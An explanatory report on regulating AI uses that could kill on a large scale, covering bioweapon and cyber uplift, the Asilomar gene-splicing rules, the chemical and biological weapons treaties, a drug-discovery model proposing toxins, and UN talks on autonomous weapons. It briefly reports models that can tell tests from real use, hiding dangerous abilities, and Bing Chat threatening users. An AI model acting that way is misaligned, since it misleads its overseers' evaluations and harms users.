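# Regulating Mass-Destructive AI Weapons and Misuse in Advance

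## Which uses of AI could kill on a large scale, and why they are hard to regulate in advance

Regulation in advance, which lawyers call *ex ante* regulation, means rules that apply before anyone has suffered harm, such as a ban on a weapon, a licence for a factory or a duty to test a product. Most of these rules are based on experience. Aviation authorities write safety rules from decades of crash reports, and medicines regulators know from past cases how a drug can go wrong. Governments have no comparable record for the most destructive uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with a pathogen that an AI model helped to make, or to have cut off a country's electricity with an AI-run cyberattack. Legislators and diplomats are writing rules for such events anyway, because the first one could kill thousands of people or more.

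### Three routes to mass harm

AI could contribute to deaths on a large scale in three main ways. Someone could use it to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Armed forces could let it choose whom to attack, or let it influence decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Attackers could also use it to break into the computer systems that hospitals and water and electricity supplies depend on.

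AI could kill on a large scale by helping people make weapons. A few years ago, a person with little laboratory training who was trying to grow a dangerous virus would have needed an experienced virologist to explain why the culture kept dying. Now a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, may be able to explain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest assessment of this danger that governments have commissioned, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

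Yet Bengio and colleagues call the effect on actual risk substantially uncertain. An attacker still has to buy equipment, obtain controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Experiments on uplift (how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with, say, a search engine) have given mixed results. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that warning alongside a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI found that the models had become better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into cells, from start to finish.

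Military AI is a different case because it could kill many people without anyone misusing a product. A drone might circle a combat zone for hours and attack any vehicle whose shape matches a stored profile, even if that vehicle is a bus, and an army might launch thousands of such drones at once. Or an AI system that sorts radar and satellite data might misclassify a rocket test as an attack and pass that result to officers who have minutes to decide on a nuclear response. Bengio and colleagues do not rate either danger. They cover general-purpose AI, and none of their chapters deals with autonomous weapons or nuclear command. They do find, however, that AI agents, which act over many steps with little supervision, still fail too often for many high-stakes settings, and that people show "automation bias", a tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. Regulation is also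 difficult because the government that would enforce a rule on such weapons owns them.

Official assessments have changed fastest on cyberattacks. An attacker could, for example, use AI to find a flaw in the software that runs a regional power grid and shut the grid down in midwinter. Heating and water pumps would stop, and hospitals would run on generators until the fuel ran out. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws organisers had planted in real software, and one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, and they could not tell whether AI had made attacks worse overall.

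That assessment is out of date. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) attributes the warning to two AI models solving the hardest hacking test AISI has built, one in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC also expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

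These judgements concern what attackers can do, and a successful attack would not necessarily kill anyone. A breached network kills people on a large scale only if essential services fail widely and stay down. By September, according to Martin, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

### Too early to know, too late to change

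In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why regulators so often miss the right moment to act. Early in a technology's life, they could easily change its course, but they don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, companies and users depend on the technology and it is hard to change. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, and AI makes both parts of it worse.

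Waiting to regulate does not by itself reveal how dangerous a model is, partly because the most direct experiment is off limits. To find out whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, a researcher would have to let novices try, which might break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often test harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and that governments keep much of the relevant data classified. Some models can also now distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

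Regulators can lose the chance to control an AI model on the day it is released. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Unlike a dangerous car, which its maker can recall years after selling it, such an open-weight model cannot be recalled. Its users can remove the safeguards with relative ease and work where no company can monitor them. Most AI tools built for biology are open-weight.

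A separate problem is the *pacing problem*, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. A legislature may need years to pass a statute, while developers release new models within months of each other. Even a yearly report proved too slow for the scientists who track the field. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they had to issue an update between editions. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) described the same gap inside the industry, where progress had outpaced several of the practices that developers use to manage risk. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) combines the two problems: safeguards are falling behind capabilities, and governments that wait for clear evidence may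 get it too late to use it.

The distinction between speed and ignorance matters for anyone drafting a rule. A law that an agency could update every few months would help a lot with speed, but it would do little about ignorance, because the agency would still need some reason to revise the rule in one direction rather than another.

### What a regulator can do

A government that decides to act has six main tools. They differ a good deal in how much it has to know beforehand.

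| Tool | How it works | What the government needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids an act or an object outright | Which uses are so harmful that no benefit could justify them |
| Licence | Forbids an activity until an authority approves it | How to tell a safe applicant from an unsafe one |
| Duty of care | Obliges people to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and leaves the choice of steps to them | Little at first; a court may later have to decide what was reasonable |
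| Disclosure | Obliges companies to reveal set facts, such as test results or accidents, to the public or an authority | Which facts are worth having |
| Technical standard | Describes in detail how to build, test or secure a product; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Which methods work |
| Liability after the fact | Makes those responsible pay once harm has occurred | Who caused the harm, and whether they can pay for it |

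Laws usually combine several of these. A licence may depend on meeting a standard, and a court can use a company's required disclosures to help decide whether the company took reasonable care. Unlike the others, liability applies only after harm has occurred. The prospect of liability can still deter people beforehand, though less so where the damage would exceed everything the responsible company owns.

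People in this field have long disagreed about how far to compel companies. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public against the most capable models and that governments would have to set and enforce safety standards. Three years later, AISI offers to help developers agree on best practice that might one day feed into formal standards, but says it does not seek to mandate anything. Governments sometimes intervene without a general rule. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do.

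### The dispute over acting before the evidence is in

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the dangers of advanced AI, writing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements and responds to them.

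Some people want governments to wait before regulating, partly because they fear legislators will guess wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that there is no past data for checking estimates of the most extreme AI risks. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what ordinary computers already make possible. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, takes a milder position. It calls for a high standard of evidence about a risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policy, meaning policy that ties them firmly to one course. A larger group led by Bommasani followed it with an article in *Science* in 2025.

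They also worry that regulation could hinder useful work. The strongest material on this comes from Bengio and colleagues, who take no side. Attackers and the engineers who repair software need the same skill to find flaws, so a broad restriction may leave networks less safe. Some abilities that could help a weapon-maker also help medical researchers. And since attackers can turn to open-weight models, a badly drawn rule could burden hospitals and security firms while barely affecting the people it was meant to restrain.

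One argument for regulating in advance is that some harms cannot be undone. When a single failure would be catastrophic, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count those nine successes among the reasons engineers neglected the warnings. They also cite the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and how this prediction led people to look for it.

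Casper and colleagues' more original point is that rules can produce the evidence that sceptics want to see before regulating. Companies have reasons not to disclose problems. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began to threaten its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise businesses against recording dangers in writing, since an opponent in court may later obtain the document. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They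 list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 of these at least in part, and the United States one.

The two sides disagree less than either tends to admit. Bommasani and co-authors also favour registration, evaluation and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that they give regulators no particular role in them. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether the law should compel companies to supply the information. The argument for compulsion seems better, because a company gains little by volunteering bad news. Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they call the burden of registering models above a certain size practically negligible. That may well be true of filling in a form, but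 it is harder to believe of an outside risk assessment. They also accuse five of the opposing article's 17 authors of leaving out their ties to industry, which is a reason to read the article carefully but does not show that it is wrong.

However, a duty to report does not stop anyone from releasing a pathogen. For bans and licences, regulators still have to decide how likely a disaster must be to justify a burdensome rule.

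### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a rule costs 1 billion dollars a year, counting both paperwork and lost research, and is meant to prevent a disaster that would do 500 billion dollars of damage. Let *p* be the chance of that disaster in any one year without the rule, and *e* the share of such disasters that the rule prevents. On average the rule then saves *p* × *e* × 500 billion dollars a year, and it breaks even when

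*p* = 1 ÷ (500 × *e*).

If the rule always works, *e* is 1 and the break-even chance is 0.2 per cent a year, or one disaster in 500 years. If it works half the time, the break-even chance is 0.4 per cent a year, or one disaster in 250 years. A government that believed the chance of disaster was 0.3 per cent a year should adopt the rule if it always works but not if it works half the time.

No government can measure *p* that finely. Roughly four years have passed since the launch of ChatGPT. If the annual chance of disaster were 0.4 per cent throughout, the probability of four years without one would be 98.4 per cent. If it were 0.1 per cent, too low to justify even the perfect rule, the probability would be 99.6 per cent. Four years without a disaster therefore do little to show which rate is correct. Ruling out an annual chance of 0.2 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence would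 take about 1,500 years without a disaster, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

Expert judgement is too coarse to supply the missing estimate of *p*. Analysts at the NCSC express their forecasts in fixed terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. The lowest, a "remote chance", covers zero to about 5 per cent. That range includes every value of *p* at which the two sides would disagree about this rule, as well as values ten times higher.

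The other numbers are also uncertain. If the rule delayed useful medicines, raising its cost to 5 billion dollars a year, the perfect version would need a 1 per cent chance of disaster to pay for itself. At the original cost, if the disaster were a pandemic that did 50 trillion dollars of damage, a chance of 0.002 per cent would be enough. Someone who fears lost research and someone who fears a pandemic can therefore disagree about whether the rule is worthwhile, even if both calculate correctly.

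A cheap rule can have the same problem. Suppose a reporting duty costs 10 million dollars a year and prevents one disaster in a hundred, because a report occasionally alerts somebody in time. It too breaks even at 0.2 per cent. But the reports may also give the government better estimates of *p* and *e* before it has to decide on the billion-dollar rule, and this calculation leaves out that benefit.

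## Earlier rules made in advance: gene splicing, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers

In 1975 biologists wrote safety rules for gene-splicing experiments, although they had no estimate of the chance that one would start an epidemic. Diplomats took much the same approach to germ weapons, poisons that nobody had yet invented, and lasers built to blind soldiers. Unlike any AI law, these rules have had decades to succeed or fail.

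### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria got out, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance. Nobody could enforce the request, but there is no record of a laboratory ignoring it.

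The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) based these safeguards on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It acknowledged that estimating the risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

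The gene-splicing rules sorted experiments into four levels of risk. For minimal-risk work, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. Low-risk work required safety cabinets for any step likely to throw droplets into the air, and researchers could not suck liquids into a pipette by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves and a room at lower air pressure than the corridor, so that air leaked in rather than out. High-risk laboratories had air locks, showers at the exit, and filters or incinerators for the exhaust air. The level depended largely on where the DNA came from. Joining DNA from two bacteria that already swap genes in nature counted as minimal risk. Putting random fragments of monkey DNA into bacteria counted as moderate risk, because the fragments might contain a hidden virus.

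Besides relying on walls and filters, biologists were breeding strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected these strains to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". Once researchers had proved that a strain was weak enough, they might be able to use a less elaborate room. A few experiments remained off limits, including splicing DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Berg and colleagues expected to move the other experiments up or down the scale as evidence came in, and they asked for annual meetings and for research on how laboratory bacteria fare in the wild.

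In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines modeled on Asilomar, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The guidelines did not cover companies spending their own money, though many followed them voluntarily. In 1977 members of Congress proposed several bills to cover everyone, but none passed.

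The NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978. Experiments around that time supported the change. In one, mice given *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most gene-splicing experiments. But the strict early rules had made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's military research site, because it could not find one in the United States.

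Scientists generally regarded the meeting and its guidelines as a success, according to The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*. It is hard to say how much harm the guidelines prevented, but it may be very little if most of the experiments were never very dangerous, as the later research suggests. There is better evidence that the guidelines could be corrected. Researchers did the experiments that Berg and colleagues had asked for, and within three years officials changed the rules in response, without waiting for Congress. This helped with both the lack of knowledge about the risks and the slowness of legislation. But the NIH could insist on compliance because it paid for the work, whereas private companies pay to train most of the leading AI models.

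Critics objected that scientists had judged the risks of their own field. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private. The meeting's organisers had also left biological warfare and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, as one of them, David Baltimore, told participants at the opening.

So the rules covered accidents but not weapons. An air lock that can keep a germ from escaping won't stop a scientist who wants to release it. Several Soviet biologists attended the meeting, and by then their government was setting up a secret programme to make weapons by gene splicing.

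### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 came into force a month after Asilomar. It now has 190 member states, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Article I forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It does not ban specific germs by name, so a vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria, but a government that grows far more than vaccine work could need is breaking the treaty.

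Lawyers call this technique the *general-purpose criterion*. It bans any agent that someone holds for a hostile purpose, whether or not it is on a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which came into force in 1997, uses it too. Under Article II, every toxic chemical or ingredient for making one counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

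Chlorine, for example, is on none of the CWC's lists, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. But it became a chemical weapon when a helicopter dropped cylinders of it on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the CWC's inspectorate, concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible.

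The purpose test also covers agents that did not exist when diplomats wrote the treaties. Article I of the BWC applies to toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a government that used AI to design a new toxin as a weapon would violate the 1972 convention.

Both treaties bind governments, which must then pass laws that bind everyone else. Making sarin, a nerve agent, was not yet a crime in Japan when the sect Aum Shinrikyo released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing seven people. Parliament outlawed making it in April 1995, a month after the sect attacked the Tokyo underground.

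### Lists, inspectors and the Novichok agents

An inspector can weigh a chemical but cannot weigh an intention. The CWC therefore adds three lists, called schedules, to its purpose test.

| List | Civilian use | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, VX | No more than one tonne per country in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Modest | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks | Yearly declarations and inspections above set quantities |
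| Schedule 3 | Large-scale | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year at a plant; inspections of larger producers |

Governments declare the relevant sites, and inspectors visit them to compare the records with what they find. Inspectors also visit some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. A member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state, though none is known to have done so. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemicals.

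That is an impressive result, but it covers only what governments chose to declare. During the Cold War, Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents known as Novichok. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, published their structures in a book in 2008, but the agents stayed off the lists. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury.

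The purpose test had made that attack illegal from the start. A listing would add duties to declare and inspect, and members could change the lists without amending the whole treaty. Under Article XV, a member sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who evaluates it within 60 days. The 41-member Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal's arrival. If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a member objects within another 90 days. An objection sends it to the annual conference of all members. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later, so even an uncontested proposal can take about a year.

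The Novichok proposal took longer, and it came only after the attack. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted it on 16 October 2018. Russia objected, but changed its position after other members accepted its proposal to list further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The conference approved both proposals on 27 November 2019. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date they took effect, 600 days after the Novichok proposal was submitted.

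It was the first change to the lists since governments agreed the treaty, and UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) treats it as an important example of cooperation. That seems fair, since Russia had to reach a deal with the countries accusing it of the Salisbury attack. But according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by 15 experts, there is still little public information about the four new entries. This makes it harder for inspectors to choose equipment that would detect the agents or protect people from them.

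### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has the purpose test but no lists or inspectors. A member country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union had that veto and was also one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. In the years around the treaty's start, it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax, and used gene splicing to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected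 to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Inspectors might have found it earlier, but biological weapons are hard to detect. A tonne of sarin could only be meant for weapons, whereas a government can keep a tiny sample of germs and grow a military stock when it wants one, using the same kind of tank in which a company makes vaccines. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and could expose companies' secrets.

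Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the BWC's meetings, nevertheless credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared (*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026). The treaty probably helped, but armies had other reasons to avoid germs, which act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. The Soviet case shows that the ban could not stop a government determined to have the weapons.

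### A drug-discovery model and the lists

In 2021, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for medicines, prepared a talk on misuse for a Swiss arms-control conference. They tested whether the company's software could propose poisons. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many molecules that appeared to be new. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* adds that the software predicted that thousands of them would be more toxic than VX. Urbina and colleagues published the result in 2022 as a warning.

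Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of AI in cancer research, therefore concludes that the experiment showed how easily a drug-discovery tool could be redirected, but did not show that its suggestions were poisonous. Margaret Kosal, a chemist who studies weapons policy, argues in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024) that making a molecule and handling it safely is hard with a known nerve agent and harder with one whose properties nobody has studied.

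Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in lists. Nobody can list a molecule until they know it exists and have some reason to think it dangerous. Diplomats needed 600 days to add four entries, and the software proposed 40,000 candidates overnight. Those figures somewhat overstate the gap, since one entry can cover a whole family of related molecules and many of the 40,000 would probably make poor weapons. Weapon-makers can also learn from a public list which molecules experts take seriously.

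The OPCW's experts also say that thousands of relatives of known chemical weapons could be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. AI tools that plan chemical syntheses might also find ways to make known agents from unlisted ingredients. The experts suggest that the OPCW itself use such tools to look for "blind spots" in the lists.

The purpose test has no such gap. If someone makes one of the 40,000 molecules to poison people, it is immediately a chemical weapon, without any vote in The Hague. Proving the purpose is difficult. Urbina's team had a lawful reason to generate its file, but a poisoner could have an identical one. Inspectors usually infer intent from physical evidence, such as a stock of chemicals much larger than any peaceful use requires, and a computer run leaves no such stock. Developing a chemical weapon is already illegal, but to prove intent at this stage, an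 investigator would have to rely on messages, search records or an informant.

The OPCW's experts acknowledge that it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. They recommend that it keep a list of companies offering synthesis-planning software, with special attention to products that anyone can use without an identity check. They also want governments to have a list of warning signs, such as unusual queries or the rapid design of new ingredients without a commercial reason. Another concern is the cloud laboratory, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots do the chemistry. A customer may never have to buy or handle chemicals, so authorities that monitor purchases could miss the work.

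These are sensible ways to gather evidence of purpose, and some sellers of synthetic DNA already check their customers like this. They will work less well for open-source tools, whose users no company can monitor. The OPCW also has a more basic problem with processing declarations. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 governments that submit them use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and staff enter the data manually. A single declaration can run to more than 2,000 pages.

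Members of the BWC have moved more slowly. In 2025 the United States invited other countries to join an initiative that would use AI to help verify compliance with the treaty, but SIPRI reports that the members' talks that year ended in procedural deadlock. At a meeting in Geneva in August 2026, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature. He warned of a gap between what the technology could do and governments' ability to prevent its misuse.

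Delegates are negotiating terms for further talks on verification and a permanent system of scientific advice, with annual reports to governments. Alongside the August meeting, UNIDIR (2026) held discussions on how the advisory system should work. By the end of August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text. Disputes over the rest could still undo this agreement, because the group works by consensus and agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole document fails. CBW Events reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about legally binding verification.

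The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference in 2027 is due to consider the result. Meyer suggested that the 2027 conference put some decisions into effect immediately, so that governments would not have to wait for the next conference, which would be in 2032.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". The BWC talks give that view some support, because governments have failed since 2001 to agree on a way to check compliance, which the treaty still lacks. A new ban would also add little, since the treaty's purpose test already covers biological weapons designed with AI.

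### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is much narrower. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study it. By 1995 the weapons were close to use. A Chinese company was offering a portable laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could fit to a rifle. That October governments adopted the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which diplomats in Geneva now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol came into force in 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined it.

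Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Governments may not transfer such weapons to anyone. But they may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors, even if a laser accidentally blinds somebody, provided they take all feasible precautions. The protocol also allows weapons that dazzle people temporarily. It does not expressly forbid anyone to develop, make or stockpile a blinding laser, and it sets up no inspection body.

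The ban on blinding lasers seems to have worked. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in 1995, and no army has openly adopted a blinding laser since, though we can't tell how many would have done so without the ban. Its drafters also knew more than the biologists at Asilomar had. Doctors already understood what a laser does to a retina, so governments could be sure about the injury before anyone had inflicted it on a large scale.

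The protocol was easier to agree on because a government could give up one kind of laser and keep the others. AI is harder to divide up. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals built its software to find medicines, and a general-purpose model that can help with a failing virus culture was not specifically designed for weapons either. A rule that copied the protocol's wording would miss both. It might cover a tool trained specifically to make pathogens more infectious, or a system for one military task, such as deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

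Blinding lasers also had little military value. A soldier who could aim one at an enemy's eyes could usually aim a rifle instead, and armies kept the lasers they found most useful. Autonomous weapons have more military value, because a drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. Governments are therefore likely to demand more before they give them up. Germ weapons are more like blinding lasers, since most armies have little use for them. However, their low military value would not deter a terrorist who wants to start an epidemic, and terrorists do not sign treaties.

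Public revulsion also helped. Most people can imagine being blinded, and campaigners could ask governments how they would care for thousands of young veterans who had lost their sight. People feel a similar horror of plague and poison gas, which helps sustain the bans on those weapons. AI models, which most people know as tools for writing emails or answering questions, do not provoke this horror so easily. A cyberattack on a power grid is even harder to picture, because its victims would die indirectly and in many places.

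## Autonomous weapons and the United Nations talks in Geneva

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty that bans blinding lasers. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to work out rules for such weapons, but they did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

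### Twelve years of talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a short general treaty with separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as mines or incendiary bombs. A protocol binds only the countries that accept it. The CCW has 128 members and no inspectors. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. A deal therefore tends to contain only what the least willing government will accept.

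Governments that wanted stricter rules than the CCW offered have twice made treaties outside it. They banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, both times without the United States, Russia and China. The absence of the largest armies later weakened the mine treaty. In 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave it because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never given up its own mines.

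According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, diplomats held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the members told this group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). It could be a treaty protocol, a political declaration or a list of good practices.

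Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, had it work from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. It had not finished by the last day, Friday 4 September 2026, and he proposed to "stop the clock" and continue that evening. The Dutch foreign minister announced an agreement the next day, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

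Fewer countries support new rules as the commitment gets firmer. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. The resolution urged the CCW's members to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups. By August 2026, just over 70 countries, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

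### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a Review Conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so diplomats met informally to get around its veto. They announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

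Under that deal, the members will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, the law that governs how armies may fight. Experts from the member governments have until 2028 to present their results. The wording does not commit anyone to a binding treaty, according to Stanciuc. But it does not rule one out, since the UN committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime also had instructions to "elaborate" it. The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Russia or the United States can still veto the result.

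About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed opening negotiations. Several of the seven made concessions in the final hours because they feared leaving without an agreement.

European governments disagreed about binding rules. France proposed a "hybrid document" with some binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules along with the United States. In September, China had asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, which committed it to very little. Peru chaired the committee responsible for the subject, and its ambassador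 had promised to run the work impartially.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, had asked for binding rules within a year and said it regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement, though she conceded that others might view it less favorably.

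### What the draft prohibits and restricts

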